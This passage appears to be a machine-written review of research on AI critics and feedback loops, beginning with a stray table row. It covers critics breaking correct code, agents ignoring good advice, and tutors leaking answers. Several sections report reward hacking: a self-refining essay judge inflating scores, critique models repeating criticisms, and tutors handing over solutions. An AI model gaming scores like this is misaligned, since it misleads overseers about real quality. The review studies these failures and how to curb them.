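| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 4.1 | 48.0% | 9.3% |

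After training that rewarded only the test result, both Qwen models edited more correct programs than before, but broke fewer of them. Most of the extra edits were therefore unnecessary but harmless, as far as the tests could show. They still give a human reviewer more to read, and they may change behaviour that the tests don't cover.

PreciseCoder's reward is two thirds the test result and one third a score for the edit. The edit score combines the share of faults repaired with the share of edited lines that were needed. To check a repair, the method substitutes it for the corresponding repair in the reference solution and runs the tests. Every training task therefore needs a known correct repair as well as tests.

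Even GPT-5.6 Sol broke 9.3% of the correct programs. If its rates held for an ordinary mix of programs, revising everything would lower the score of any agent that already solved more than about 90% of its tasks. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any critic with a no-critic control on the same budget. The searches it studied, which keep the best result so far, tolerated a critic's random errors but not errors that repeatedly pushed the search in the wrong direction. Rules for when to ignore the critic reduced the average loss but did not prevent harm on every dataset.

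### Good advice that the agent does not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave close to ideal feedback to three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the attempt, the correct answer and, if available, a full solution, then explained which step was wrong. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation contained it. Each tested model had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

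With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, compared with 85.9%. But progress slowed after two to four rounds. On AIME, the best agents ended 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, they ended 3 to 8 points below it.

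A language model classified the errors that the Claude agents still made on four benchmarks after ten attempts. It attributed 63 to 100% of them to the agent's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and at most 31% to poor feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels. But an agent may understand the feedback and still be unable to do the next step. When multiplying five-digit numbers under the rules of base-16 arithmetic, no agent got more than 20% right after ten attempts.

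Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for these failures and found no support for them. Agents that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant to feedback. Neither the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different agents also got stuck on different questions, so bad questions alone did not cause the failures. On multiple-choice questions, agents often returned to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

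One possible remedy for that habit is to make the agent's sampling more random in each round, but this did little by itself. It helped more when the agent also generated 25 answers and discarded any that had already failed, though scores remained below the target. On multiple-choice questions, part of the improvement may come simply from eliminating wrong options.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-weight models, using each as both agent and adviser. The agent had up to ten attempts and stopped once its answer was correct. The table gives the average improvement over the first attempt, in percentage points. Linguini contains language puzzles, and ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

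| Benchmark | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from the agent's own model | Feedback from the best adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

About half of the gain with the best adviser came from retrying alone. The other half probably overstates the effect of the advice somewhat, because the researchers picked the best adviser for each agent after seeing the results. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, advisers also saw details of the failed tests.

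The choice of agent explained 77 to 97% of the variation in improvement between agent-adviser pairs, and the choice of adviser explained only 1 to 12%. The models ranged from 1 to 120 billion parameters and none had been trained to advise, so these results don't show that training an adviser is pointless. They do suggest that the same advice can help one agent much more than another. Models that were better at the task also weren't reliably better advisers. In 29 to 41% of comparisons, the adviser that solved fewer problems on its own helped the agent more.

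One remedy is to train the critic for a particular agent. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the agent follows the advice, and that aspect of the work improves. Training alternates between the critic and the agent so that the advice still suits the agent as its abilities change.

### Higher scores for worse essays

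Some tasks have no tests or reference answers, so a language model has to score the work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Three people then rated each version using the same criteria, and nobody rated two versions of the same essay.

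With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Only the human ratings for grammar and punctuation kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure, and it happened here without any training.

A fresh copy of the judge that saw only one version at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop, not from using a model as judge alone. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier versions, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and human ratings improved in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of the same model have the same blind spots, and that a shared history leads them towards the same mistakes.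 A reflector that starts as a copy of the agent's model could have this problem too.

A similar case comes from *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted an incomplete proof in seven rounds, while a fresh critic rejected it every time. Fresh critics are a useful safeguard, but the system still accepted an incorrect proof of another problem.

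Rewarding the text of a critique allows other kinds of reward hacking. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for making the same criticisms as people. When the reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the model covered, it produced too many criticisms. A reward that also penalised irrelevant criticisms worked until late in training, when the model began repeating the same one. The researchers then told the model that scored the critiques to check for repetition. SCOPE's dense reward, which also depends partly on the text of the critique, might have similar weaknesses.

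### Advice that gives away the answer

A reflector rewarded for the agent's next success can earn that reward by solving the task itself and telling the agent the answer. If it sees the reference answer during training, it can pass that on without solving the task, and it will learn nothing useful for deployment, where there is no reference answer. A reflector without the reference answer can still improve results by giving its own answer, but then the agent adds little. One coding agent, for example, copied much of its code from a detailed critic.

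Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, measured this problem in mathematics tutoring, where a trained tutor model helps a frozen student model. An earlier method had tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so giving the answer raised the reward. Macina and colleagues test the student on a similar new problem and hide everything the tutor wrote. The student can use only its own notes. If it solves a share p₀ of its attempts at the new problem before tutoring and a larger share p₁ afterwards, the tutor's reward is based on

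(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Another rule penalizes the tutor instead if it gives away the solution or makes a false statement. The table shows the effect of removing one part of the method at a time from a 4-billion-parameter tutor.

| Training method | Student's gain on new problems | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the penalty rule | 0.23 | 61% |
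| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% |

The student gained about the same amount in every case, so a reward based on its success could not distinguish teaching from giving away the solution. Without the penalty, the tutor gave away most solutions even though this no longer brought extra reward. The 13% figure is unreliable because many of those conversations were cut off or had empty turns. Each row also comes from a single training run. Even with the full method, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly a third of conversations, though the 27-billion-parameter version did so in only 9%, the same as before training.

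Training could reward a reflector's advice according to the agent's success on a new task of the same type. In-context Training instead has the agent replay the tasks that the reflector has just read about. Using a new task would remove the reward for passing on a specific answer, but also the reward for pointing out a specific mistake, which is what an agent needs when it retries a task.

Another approach is to detect leaks. Jiang and colleagues' filter hides the final answer only if it appears in full, so it can miss a paraphrase. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions for other models and penalises it when the new wording makes the reference answer much easier to predict. This check caught three paraphrased leaks in a worked example, and accuracy changed little when the researchers varied the penalty threshold.

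### Nothing to learn when every attempt fails

Because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, a group that fails entirely gives it no signal. For a group of G attempts that each succeed with probability p, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success and one failure as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and 8% when p is 1%. For an advising reflector, the group consists of several pieces of advice on the same attempt, and p is the chance that the agent succeeds after receiving one of them. Before training, CTRL's critic had a repair rate of 2.5%. At that rate, 18% of groups of eight critiques of a wrong program would include a success if all the programs were equally hard to repair, and fewer would if some were harder than others.

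Differences in task difficulty make the problem worse. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MBPP tasks in groups of four attempts, and 83% of the attempts failed. If all the tasks had been equally hard, about 47% of the groups would have given no signal. The actual figure was 74%, because failures were concentrated on the hard tasks.

Most remedies help the model during training so that it sometimes succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model's answer with part of a correct solution and adjusts the length of that part until some attempts succeed. *MENTOR* (2026) adds a hint only to problems on which every attempt failed. In its example, a hint about a set-theory question led to at least three correct answers, but the question was yes-or-no, so the hint may only have made the model switch its answer.

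A hint that gives away too much restores the training signal without teaching the model to solve the problem. *Learning to Hint* therefore trains the hint writer to give hints that produce a mix of successes and failures and help the model succeed later without them.

Training can also use failures. In a worked example from *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a model failed a problem eight times. Four attempts reached the length limit without running code, and three others ran code based on the same kind of faulty plan. The model would learn nothing from this group under GRPO. The paper's method shows a teacher model what went wrong and trains the original model to match the teacher, so the original model can learn from the problem without a successful attempt.
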